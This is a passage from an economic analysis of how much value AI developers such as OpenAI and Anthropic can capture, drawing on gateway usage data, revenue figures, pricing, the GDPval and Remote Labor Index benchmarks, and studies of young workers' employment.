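Customers may instead choose cheaper models, as happened with OpenAI in July. Peterson calculates from Vercel's data that the number of OpenAI tokens passing through Vercel's gateway nearly doubled in a month, while their value at published prices rose by only about 15%. Vercel found that 85% of the added volume went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family, which cut the average price of an OpenAI token to 58% of its June level.

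This is weaker evidence of a price war than it first appears. With June's mix of models, the average price across the gateway would have been almost flat in July, so the decline came from customers' choice of models, not cuts to list prices. Some of the new OpenAI volume may have been work that nobody would have bought at a higher price, in which case OpenAI gained 15% without losing anything. Vercel values every request at list price, so its data also omit any discounts developers give large customers.

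### Competition from open-weight models

The maker of an open-weight model cannot charge much more for it than it would cost another company to host. These models have quickly taken a large share of the work on Vercel's gateway but a much smaller share of the spending, according to August figures in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
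|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

Vaughan-Nichols calculated that a token from a closed model cost about 7.8 times as much in August as one from an open-weight model. Closed developers still received 86% of the spending. But customers bought more than half of their tokens from open-weight models with the other 14%, so little of the value of the work done with those tokens can be going to any developer.

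The rise in spending on open-weight models from June to July threatens OpenAI and Anthropic more than the rise in volume does. Vercel attributes the rise in spending almost entirely to new models from two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, which charged more than 11 times DeepSeek's price per token. Vercel considers them the first open-weight models to do a meaningful share of the work that customers used to give to closed ones. The four largest closed developers' share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell to 89% in July, after being at least 93% in each of the previous seven months.

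Open-weight developers have trouble collecting revenue too. Huxiu's *DeepSeek涨价背后* (2026) points out that many customers use their models through other companies' clouds, so the developer may get neither the customer nor the money. DeepSeek raised its prices on 17 August, partly to find out whether customers would stay. Five days later, according to Vaughan-Nichols, open-weight models accounted for 62% of the gateway's tokens, a single-day record. The price increase evidently did not send customers back to closed models, though some may have moved from DeepSeek to another open-weight supplier.

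Usage on OpenRouter, another service that offers many models, is even more lopsided. Chu (2026) reports in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion tokens there in one week of October, and American models 18.97 trillion. But developers who use OpenRouter or Vercel's gateway have chosen a service that makes it easy to compare and change models. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon on a yearly contract would not appear in either dataset.

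### How easily customers switch

A customer on Vercel's gateway can change models by editing one line of code. Vercel found that three in five teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July changed at least a quarter of their model mix. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November that models on the gateway had a half-life of six weeks. However, some of that turnover is customers moving from one Claude model to the next, which costs Anthropic nothing.

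For more direct evidence, Peterson cites *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper by Mert Demirer and colleagues on companies that host the same open-weight models. When one host's price changed, some customers moved to another. Buyers should behave this way when the products are identical, so the finding is weaker evidence of whether a customer would leave Claude for a cheaper model that behaves differently.

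Export controls suspended Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's most expensive models, for three weeks. After it returned on 1 July, its daily volume recovered almost exactly, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month had not used it before. Most of the earlier users had apparently found substitutes, so they were not locked in, but enough new customers paid the model's high price to replace them.

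Switching is probably harder for a large company that has built a model into its software, tested it on its own data and trained staff to use it. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said that businesses were still early in adopting open-weight models and that many programming tools needed adapting to work with any model. He expected open-weight models to benefit as the tools improved, because customers would find it easier to leave their current provider. For now, the need to adapt these tools probably slows the adoption of open-weight models.

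### Why some customers still pay more

Customers on the gateway consider more than price. Anthropic received 65% of spending in July for 30% of the tokens, and its average token cost 4.4 times as much as other developers' tokens, up from 3.4 times in June. Anthropic also received more than 80% of the spending on coding, although DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the volume.

Ruben Garcia Jr., a developer in Dallas, divides his spending in a similar way. Huxiu, citing the news site *Rest of World*, reports that he pays about $700 a month for AI. He spends $200 of that on three Chinese suppliers, which handle about 90% of the tasks, including most of the coding. The other $500 goes to Claude and ChatGPT for the hardest planning and for checking the results. He pays the American companies more than 20 times as much per task, presumably because a mistake in the plan would spoil the cheaper work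 that follows.

The premium depends on a lead that may be modest. Stanford HAI (2026), an AI institute at Stanford University, reported that the best closed model was 3.3% ahead of the best open-weight model in March, on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The gap had widened from 0.5% in August 2024. Anthropic's rating of 1,503 against DeepSeek's 1,424 implies that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 61% of the time. The leaderboard doesn't measure performance on long tasks, where a small advantage per answer can matter more because one error may ruin hours of work.

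Customers also don't always want the best model. In August the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic's strongest model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools did well. But Willison (2026), citing the same article, noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Its cheaper models were evidently good enough to sell well at prices far above those of open-weight rivals.

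The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks people exaggerate the threat from open-weight models. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he argues that closed developers are also quickly reducing the cost of any given level of performance, so a cheap open-weight model has to compete with cheap closed models as well as the best ones. This is a good reason to expect closed developers to keep customers, but not to expect them to keep much of the value, because they would be keeping those customers by charging less.

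Peterson adds that published weights don't remove the need for computing, private training data and systems for serving customers, and that open-weight developers might stop publishing their models if they caught up with the leaders.

### Scarce computing and growing demand

Price cuts win business only if the seller has enough computing capacity to serve the new customers. If it doesn't, prices can stay well above cost. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. But the companies that own the chips and data centres can also charge more, so much of the benefit may go to them. A developer gains most from a shortage if it arranged its capacity earlier at a lower price.

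The shortage may also ease. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Peterson calculates that OpenAI's planned data centres could support about $100 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2028 if revenue per gigawatt stays at its 2025 level. More capacity across the industry would make that level harder to sustain by letting rivals compete on price.

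Lower prices can still increase total revenue if customers buy enough extra. On Vercel's gateway, volume rose by 59% in July and spending by 37%, even though the average price fell. Those figures don't show how much of the growth the lower price caused, because businesses were adopting AI anyway. To keep revenue steady after a 13-fold price cut, a developer would need 13 times the volume. The added work would also tend to be worth less per task, since customers didn't think it worth buying at the old price.

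### What cloud partners take

Developers also give up part of their revenue to the companies that help sell their models. The 16% that Anthropic's cloud partners keep came to $351 million in 2025, or 7.6% of Anthropic's total revenue, according to figures Peterson cites. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap.

Anthropic's revenue includes these fees, so its capture share is slightly higher than the share it can spend. The fees are small compared with the price differences between models, but cloud companies also sell Anthropic computing power, and some develop competing models. They could use that position to demand more.

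### What gross margins can show

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. If competition had forced prices down to the cost of computing, developers would have almost no gross margin. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's margin after the cost of running models for paying users had risen from 52% at the end of 2024 to about 70% in October 2025. It later reported that Anthropic expected a gross margin of about 40% for 2025, up from minus 94% in 2024.

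Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $17 billion. Even if all of that spending had gone on serving customers, about 41% of revenue would have been left. Some of the spending paid for training and research, so the margin on sales before marketplace fees and other costs was probably higher.

Developers are therefore charging well above the cost of computing. But a high gross margin doesn't mean a high capture share, because the two are related by

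capture share = (computing cost ÷ value of the work) ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The table applies this to the $50 task, with computing that costs either $1 or $10.

| Gross margin | Capture share, $1 of computing | Capture share, $10 of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 20% |
| 40% | 3.3% | 33% |
| 70% | 6.7% | 67% |
| 80% | 10% | 100% |

If computing costs $1 and the developer earns a 70% margin, the developer charges $3.33 and the customer keeps more than 93% of the value. The developer's share is much larger when AI is only a little cheaper than the worker, as it may be for long tasks that use a lot of computing. Cheaper computing makes AI more attractive to employers, but it lowers the developer's share unless its margin rises.

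### The capture shares that the evidence allows

This evidence makes some capture shares more plausible than others, but it doesn't measure the share directly, because nobody has matched developers' revenue to the value of the work their models do. Where several models can do a job equally well, the price should approach the cost of computing, which is 2% of the value in the $50 example and could fall further. Nordhaus's estimates suggest a share of 8% to 23% if AI developers do about as well as past innovators. If an open-weight model did the $50 task for $1 and a closed one could charge 7.8 times as much, the closed model's developer would receive about 16% of the task's value.

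A reasonable range for developers' share across the whole market is therefore about 2% to 25%, and 10% is a fair working assumption. A developer could capture half the value or more on some tasks, if it had the only model that could do them or if computing cost nearly as much as the worker. It could do so across the economy for decades only with a lead that rivals could not close, which is unlikely because the price of each new ability falls quickly.

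If developers captured 25% of the value AI creates, AI would have to create about $2.9 trillion of value a year to meet Peterson's optimistic revenue requirement, or $11 trillion to meet the reference one. If they captured 2%, it would have to create about $37 trillion or $140 trillion. The last amount is more than the whole world now produces in a year, so if competition pushed the share down to 2%, AI could replace every worker at today's wages and developers would still not earn the reference revenue.

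## What customers pay for now

Most of Anthropic's income comes from businesses that pay for its models by usage. Its prospectus divides revenue into metered use and subscriptions, and *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives the amounts.

| Source of Anthropic's revenue | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metered use | $3.80 billion (83%) | $13.06 billion (80%) |
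| Subscriptions | $0.79 billion (17%) | $3.22 billion (20%) |

The subscription line includes team and enterprise plans as well as individual ones, so individual subscribers supply less than a fifth of revenue, possibly much less. Many of them also use Claude for work. Anthropic calls these users "prosumers", meaning people such as researchers, developers, analysts and writers. It records the cost of free users' computing as a marketing expense, because it hopes that people who try Claude will persuade their employers to buy it.

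OpenAI depends more on consumers. When it announced its funding round in March 2026, it said that businesses supplied more than 40% of its revenue and would supply as much as consumers by the end of the year. Consumers' share can be roughly checked against its 100 million paying users. If each paid $144 a year, the average consumer subscription under Peterson's assumed prices, they would bring in $14.4 billion, or 29% of OpenAI's $50 billion run rate. If each paid the standard American price of $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion, or 48%.

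Much of this consumer income probably has little to do with anyone's job. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI and Harvard, reports that about 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work by mid-2025, based on software classification of more than a million conversations on consumer accounts. The sample included both free and paying users, and paying users may well use ChatGPT more for work. Conversations unrelated to the user's job can also replace someone's labour, for example if a person drafts a will with ChatGPT instead of paying a solicitor.

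Anthropic doesn't depend heavily on any one customer. Its five largest accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Nolan reports, and none reached 10%. By September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in over $100,000 in the preceding 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Customers that Anthropic later found were breaking its usage policies accounted for 5% to 7% of this year's revenue.

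Existing customers are also buying much more. Net revenue retention compares what the same customers pay now with what they paid a year ago, and Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) puts Anthropic's at about 900%. Total quarterly revenue grew roughly twelvefold over the year. If every customer from a year ago now paid nine times as much, they would account for about three quarters of current sales. This estimate is rough because Anthropic excludes individual subscribers from its retention figure.

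### How much of it is programming

Anthropic (2026) reported in February that Claude Code, its programming agent, had annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion, over twice the level at the start of the year. The whole company's annualised revenue was then $14 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026), so Claude Code supplied about 18%. Programming's share must have been higher, because makers of rival coding tools such as Cursor also buy access to Claude. Anthropic's sales have grown almost fivefold since then, and the share may have changed.

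Spending per user in the third quarter suggests that programming still matters a great deal. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people on Claude's Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Enterprise users, who did use it, spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month ($18,000 a year). For an engineer who costs $200,000 a year to employ, the tool pays for itself if it makes that engineer 9% more productive, so even the heaviest use can make commercial sense without redundancies.

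Spread over a billion knowledge workers, Peterson's optimistic revenue requirement came to $61 a month each and his reference requirement to $233. At $75, ordinary office users at companies with an Enterprise plan may already be spending roughly the optimistic amount. But their employers chose to buy the product and are presumably mostly in rich countries. Most of the billion earn much less, and their employers would find $61 a month harder to justify.

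### The slowdown in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, after growing by 144% the quarter before. The increase was also smaller in dollars. The table uses Nolan's figures for the second and third quarters and an estimate for the first from Blodget (2026), *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Added since previous quarter |
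|---|---|---|
| First | $4.8 billion | – |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion |

Blodget argued from preliminary results that Anthropic had barely grown between July and September, and the final figures roughly support him. July's run rate of $65 billion is $5.4 billion a month. That leaves about $11.5 billion for August and September together, which is a run rate of $69 billion, only 6 or 7% above July's.

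Price cuts explain little of this. Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts had reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. If usage had been the same without them, growth would have been about 51%. Competition probably mattered more. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had a poor quarter relative to its rivals, because users disliked several of its new models and OpenAI's were impressive. He also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer, and he expected growth to recover. The *Financial Times* figures that Willison relays fit the competition explanation. After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, its annualised revenue had risen by 35% to over $40 billion partway through the same quarter.

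Anthropic also says that demand exceeds its available computing. If so, its sales would have grown faster with more data centres. Data from Ramp, which provides corporate payment cards, make it less likely that this shortage is the whole explanation. According to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), spending by the heaviest AI users among more than 85,000 American businesses peaked in July. Some of the largest customers seem to have been limiting their spending. But a business that buys Claude through Amazon pays Amazon, so Ramp's data may miss many of the contracts that bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

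Growth of 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year, while Peterson's reference case at the spring price needs only 41% a *year*, so none of this is alarming in itself. Keeping up the required growth for ten years is harder, because Anthropic has to keep releasing successful models. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, notes that over 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. This makes Nordhaus's 7% estimate for an innovation's first year a better guide to the share of its models' value that Anthropic might keep than his lifetime average of 2.2%, though customers who move to each new version of Claude aren't necessarily paying extra for it.

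### How often customers hand over a whole task

Anthropic's Economic Index is a recurring study of how people use Claude. The company's models sort large samples of conversations into categories so staff don't have to read them. A conversation counts as automation if the user gives an instruction and takes the result, or only passes error messages back to Claude. It counts as augmentation if the user works through the task with Claude, for instance by revising a draft or asking it to check an argument.

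In a November 2025 sample of Claude.ai conversations, which Anthropic published in January 2026, 45% were automation and 52% augmentation. Three months earlier, automation had been slightly ahead, at 49% to 47%, so there was no steady move towards handing work over. Automation was much more common among businesses that connected their own software to Claude, making up 77% of their exchanges in an August 2025 sample.

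The second figure matters more for revenue because metered use brings in four fifths of Anthropic's sales. If 77% of metered spending and 45% of subscription spending went on automation, the total would be about 71% of revenue. This estimate is crude because it treats every exchange as equally expensive, and the business sample left out customers who buy through cloud marketplaces. Both samples also predate most of Anthropic's current sales and the January 2026 launch of Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files and carries out office tasks across several applications. Cowork is designed to take on longer pieces of work, so the automated share may well have risen.

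But handing over a task doesn't necessarily replace a worker. Suppose a hotel chain's software sends Claude 10,000 guest reviews a day and asks which ones mention the plumbing. Every exchange counts as automation because no person takes part, but if nobody used to read the reviews, nobody has lost any work. Conversely, when an engineer spends all day discussing a design with Claude, that counts as augmentation, even if the team then needs one fewer engineer.

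OpenAI's *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) follows the same companies over time, a sensible design that keeps new customers from inflating the growth. Among firms that already had ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025, the amount of text the models produced had roughly quadrupled by March 2026, according to Peterson. But the figure leaves out metered use that OpenAI bills separately, and the amount of text is a poor measure of work. A newer model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it gives the same answer as its predecessor. Four times as much text also doesn't mean four times as much income for OpenAI when the customer pays by the seat.

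### Which budget the money comes from

A company can pay for AI by spending less on wages, other software or outsourcing, or by increasing its total spending. Developers' accounts don't show which of these their customers are doing, so the evidence has to come from the customers, and there is little of it.

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025. Innovation budgets, which fund experiments, supplied 7% of their spending on language models, down from a quarter a year earlier. The rest came from the regular budgets of technology and business departments, which suggests companies had begun to treat AI as a normal running cost. The survey doesn't show what they gave up to pay for it. A department can get a larger technology budget by agreeing to hire fewer people.

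The most specific evidence is for outsourcing. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project based partly on interviews at 52 organisations, became famous for its claim that 95% of them were getting no return from generative AI. It also reported that some of the successful ones had cut $2 million to $10 million a year from contracts for customer service and document processing, and some spent 30% less on outside agencies, mostly without large cuts to their own staff. The sample was small and not random, so the percentages are not very reliable. Still, the savings suggest that looking only at the payrolls of companies that use AI can miss replacement. If a bank cancels a contract with a call centre in Manila, the people who answered the phones lose the work, but the bank's own payroll doesn't change.

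Spending on AI can also replace spending on other software, for example when a company uses Claude to build a tool it used to rent. That would give AI developers income without directly replacing the customer's staff. But software budgets are much smaller than payrolls, which limits how much they could earn this way.

Anthropic's third-quarter sales come to $68 billion a year. If all of that came out of wages, employers would have to eliminate the equivalent of 680,000 jobs paying $100,000 each just to break even. If they expected to keep nine tenths of the value, as in the working assumption of a 10% capture share, they would have to eliminate 6.8 million. The same customers increased their spending on Claude about ninefold in a year, and companies rarely reorganise that quickly. Much of the money is therefore probably new spending, some of it made before any savings. Customers can pay out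 of profits for a while, but they will eventually want lower costs or higher sales in return.

### Charging for the result

Charging per finished result comes closest to selling labour, because the buyer can compare the price directly with the cost of paying a person to do the same work. The customer-service company Intercom charges 99 cents for each enquiry that its AI agent, Fin, resolves. Sierra, which Sequoia used as its example of software sold as a service, reported annualised revenue of $100 million in November 2025, less than two years after its launch.

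Defining a result is difficult even in customer service, where it should be easy. Intercom counts an enquiry as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for anything more, though some of those who leave have presumably given up. Pricing by result has not replaced older methods. Salesforce began by charging $2 for each conversation with its AI agents in 2024, then added a price for each action and later licences for each employee, partly because customers wanted predictable bills.

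Customers also pay these companies rather than paying the developer directly. If Fin uses 10 cents' worth of a developer's model to resolve an enquiry, the developer receives 10 cents and Intercom keeps the other 89 cents. Peterson reports no income so far from the outcome pricing that OpenAI proposed for scientific work.

Developers have a good reason to want contracts that charge a fixed price per result. Anthropic states in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Customers who pay for metered use keep that saving, and Anthropic needs them to run about two thirds more tasks to earn the same revenue. If Anthropic charged a fixed price per result, it would keep the saving until a competitor offered a lower price.

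### Advertising

Advertising is the largest source of income that clearly doesn't require AI to do anyone's job. OpenAI's advertising income grew about thirtyfold between March and December 2026, from a very low base. The money comes from companies' marketing budgets, and much of it would presumably have gone to Google and Meta otherwise.

Meta's and Google's advertising revenues indicate how large OpenAI's could become. Meta earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, or $48 for each of the roughly 3.3 billion people who used its apps daily. If OpenAI earned as much from each of a billion ChatGPT users who saw advertisements, it would take in $48 billion a year. That is 14% of the revenue it needs in Peterson's optimistic case and under 4% of what it needs in the reference case. Google earned about $265 billion from advertising in 2024, which would cover 76% of what OpenAI needs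 in the optimistic case or 20% in the reference case.

ChatGPT might earn more per user than Meta, because people often ask it what to buy, as they do with Google. But advertisements could make users trust its answers less, and most of the questions people ask it have nothing to do with buying anything. OpenAI would need to become one of the largest advertising companies in history, though Google and Meta have shown that a company can grow that large on advertising.

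Anthropic isn't trying to sell advertising. It promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, and Rijo found no mention of advertising in its prospectus. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* describes Anthropic's business as software that brands and agencies will use to replace their traditional ways of working. Anthropic may therefore still take money from advertising budgets by doing some of the work that agencies charge for.

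### Drugs and other discoveries

AI developers could earn money from scientific discoveries without displacing workers, because a discovery such as a new drug is a new product. Peterson lists several early steps toward this. Anthropic bought the biotechnology startup Coefficient Bio, has teams working on enzymes and drug discovery, and has tried connecting its agents to laboratory instruments at the drug company Genentech. Isomorphic Labs, which began as part of Google DeepMind, is developing its own drug candidates.

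The sums are small so far. In January 2024 Isomorphic signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis for $82.5 million upfront and up to about $2.9 billion more if the research succeeds. Even the full $2.9 billion, paid over many years, would be little more than Anthropic now takes in over two weeks.

Royalties on a successful drug last longer but are also modest compared with the valuations. If a drug sold $5 billion a year, which would make it a major success, and the AI developer received a 5% royalty for helping to discover it, the developer would earn $250 million a year. OpenAI and Anthropic would need royalties from about 2,900 such drugs to reach Peterson's optimistic requirement, and American regulators approve only around 50 new drugs a year. Most drugs also take about a decade to get from the laboratory to patients, so a drug would have to enter development very soon to pay royalties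 by 2036.

A developer could earn more by owning the drug, as Isomorphic intends to, but it would have to pay for the clinical trials and bear the loss when they fail. Partners may also decide that they don't need the developer. Peterson's example is Figure, a robotics company that ended its collaboration with OpenAI because it needed models built specifically for its robots. Ginkgo could use an outside model, GPT-5, because designing an experiment is easy to separate from running it. In both cases the company that sells the finished product is well placed to keep the profit.

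### Companies that sell the finished work

OpenAI and Anthropic have both started to back companies that sell services. OpenAI controls the Deployment Company and has a stake in Thrive Holdings, which buys accounting and IT-support firms and reorganises them around AI. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a services company with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs.

A developer that owns part of a business using its AI can collect some of the saving it would otherwise lose to competition. For example, an accounting firm might have $10 million in yearly fees and $6 million in staff costs. If AI costing $100,000 let it do the same work with a third fewer people, its profit would rise by $1.9 million. A developer that only sold access would receive the $100,000. If it also owned a fifth of the firm, its share of the extra profit would be worth another $380,000. The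 advantage would last until other accountants adopted the same tools and cut their fees.

In that example, the extra profit comes entirely from employing fewer accountants. If the firm instead kept everyone and took on more clients, the income would come from augmentation. Services companies are therefore a poor example of income that doesn't depend on replacing labour, and some may be the most direct way to profit from it. A firm that only helps customers install AI is different because it sells advice and engineering, though its customers may be buying that help to reduce their own staff.

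OpenAI's claim on the profits is also weaker than "control" implies. According to Axios reports that Peterson cites, outside investors in the Deployment Company are promised a minimum return of 17.5%, their profits are capped, and OpenAI has guaranteed that they can sell their stakes after five years. If the venture does badly, OpenAI may owe them money.

Peterson uses Accenture to show how much a services business could contribute. The consulting firm has about 780,000 employees and produced $10.9 billion in free cash flow in its 2025 financial year. In year ten of the reference case, OpenAI needs $330 billion in free cash flow and Anthropic needs $367 billion, so a business the size of Accenture would supply about 3% of what either company needs. In the optimistic case, OpenAI needs $139 billion and Anthropic $154 billion, and such a business would supply 7 or 8%.

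Peterson allows for an exception if AI makes services far more productive or profitable. Accenture brings in about $90,000 in revenue per employee, while Anthropic, with a staff of 5,300, brought in more than $6.6 million per employee over the past year. A services company between the two could earn much higher margins than Accenture does, but it would have to deliver the work with far fewer people, so this exception also depends on replacing labour.

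### Whether the other income is enough

For OpenAI, the alternatives are substantial but still mostly hypothetical. Advertising to a billion users at Meta's rate per user would bring in $48 billion, and the 200 million consumer subscriptions in Peterson's illustration would add $29 billion. Together they would cover 22% of OpenAI's optimistic requirement and 6% of the reference one. If OpenAI's advertising income, now just over 1% of Google's, grew to match Google's, those shares would rise to 85% and 22%. OpenAI could then justify its spring valuation with little revenue from employers, if investors accepted a 10% discount rate and it kept 40% of its revenue as cash.

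Anthropic has no comparable alternative. It has ruled out advertising, individuals account for less than a fifth of its sales, and its scientific work has not yet produced significant income. Its valuation depends on businesses spending many times what they spend now. They could do that without cutting staff if Claude makes their employees productive enough and they can sell what those employees produce. Making workers more productive is therefore Anthropic's realistic alternative to replacing them.

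## Whether AI is replacing paid work so far

If customers were buying AI mainly to replace staff, AI would need to be able to finish work that employers pay for, and employers would need fewer people. Researchers have tested AI on samples of real work and looked for job losses in payroll records and surveys. AI now matches professionals on many separate office tasks, but it still fails most complete freelance projects. The clearest sign of replacement is weak hiring of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, though economists disagree about how much of the weakness is due to AI.

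### Separate professional tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and completed an example of each. A model receives the same instructions and files, and another expert compares its work with the professional's without knowing which is which. The model succeeds if the expert prefers its version or rates the two equal.

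In the first results, from autumn 2025, the best model succeeded in nearly half of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported success rates of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It has released stronger models since.

At these success rates, an employer would save a great deal of time even though someone still has to check the results. Suppose a task takes a professional eight hours and checking the AI's version takes one. If the professional redoes every failed task from scratch, the average time per task is about five hours at a 48% success rate and under two and a half hours at 83%. At the higher rate, one person could do the work of three. Whether the employer keeps the other two depends on how much more work its customers want.

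The example leaves out the effort of deciding what to ask for. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas an accountant may spend a morning finding out why a client's figures don't add up. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on such tests to rise along with AI's practical usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

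### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, presents a harder test. It uses 240 projects collected from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, including architecture, animation, product design, data analysis and web applications. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good.

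When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent passed only 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026 the best rate was 15.8%. The strongest current models are newer than any in the table.

| AI agent | Success rate | Approximate number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
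| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Some of the improvement came from better testing conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models had professional design software and a separate AI agent to criticise their drafts. The spending limit also rose from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. These changes make the comparison with 2025 less exact, but a customer who seriously wanted AI to do the work would make similar arrangements.

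In the first tests, evaluators complained most often about amateurish quality and missing or unfinished files. Some later failures were harder to spot. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI agent as the judge, and the agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. An employer that relied on AI to check AI would therefore accept a lot of work that a client would reject.

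At a 15.8% success rate, trying AI on every project would save clients little or nothing. If success doesn't depend on a project's price, each attempt saves an average of $100 in freelancers' fees, but only $32 on a $200 project, before the cost of computing and checking. Clients can save more by choosing projects that suit AI. Its early successes were mostly in audio editing, simple images, reports and data retrieval.

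The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate on projects stayed level or rose slightly as the time a person needs to complete them increased. So a job made up of long projects isn't necessarily safe from AI, although AI still fails at some tasks that take a professional very little time, such as transcribing music.

### Why test scores are a poor guide to jobs

High scores can exaggerate the threat to jobs. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want and deal with their complaints, and an employee has to know which colleague to ask and take responsibility when something goes wrong. Neither test measures these parts of the work. Scale Labs also left out projects that needed physical work, direct contact with the client or a long wait to see the results.

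Low scores can also understate the threat. An agent that completes four fifths of an animation fails the Remote Labor Index, but a freelancer who starts from that draft might finish in half the usual time. The index excludes contact with clients, so it leaves out customer service, where companies have been quick to use AI. Customers may also accept worse work if it is cheap enough. A café that takes a passable $5 logo instead of a good $200 one has replaced a designer, but the index would count the logo as a failure.

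### Young workers in the United States

In the best-known employment study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect and divided them into five groups.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

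This gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude's users mostly hand tasks over to it, but not in those where they mostly work through tasks with it. That is what one would expect if AI were replacing some beginners and assisting others.

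The main weakness of the study is that exposed and unexposed occupations differ in many ways besides AI. For example, most workers in office jobs are graduates, unlike most workers in the least exposed jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for education, the decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. It is hard to know which figure to prefer, because the adjustment may remove the effects of disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or it may remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach.

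The effect also looks smaller in national data. In the ADP sample, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the relative fall was only 2 points, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical American firms, and more of their staff work in exposed occupations.

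Another objection, about timing, comes from a critique by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who is Google's chief economist, published by the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. EIG (2026) shows that job vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. A firm that stops advertising jobs shrinks later, as people leave and it doesn't replace them, so employment could have fallen after November 2022 even if AI had no effect.

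Brynjolfsson and colleagues give good evidence that firms were not only correcting for over-hiring during the pandemic. Employment in exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, but by November 2022 it was back to about its pre-pandemic level relative to other occupations. If firms had only been correcting for over-hiring, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the result. Other causes are still possible, including remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners.

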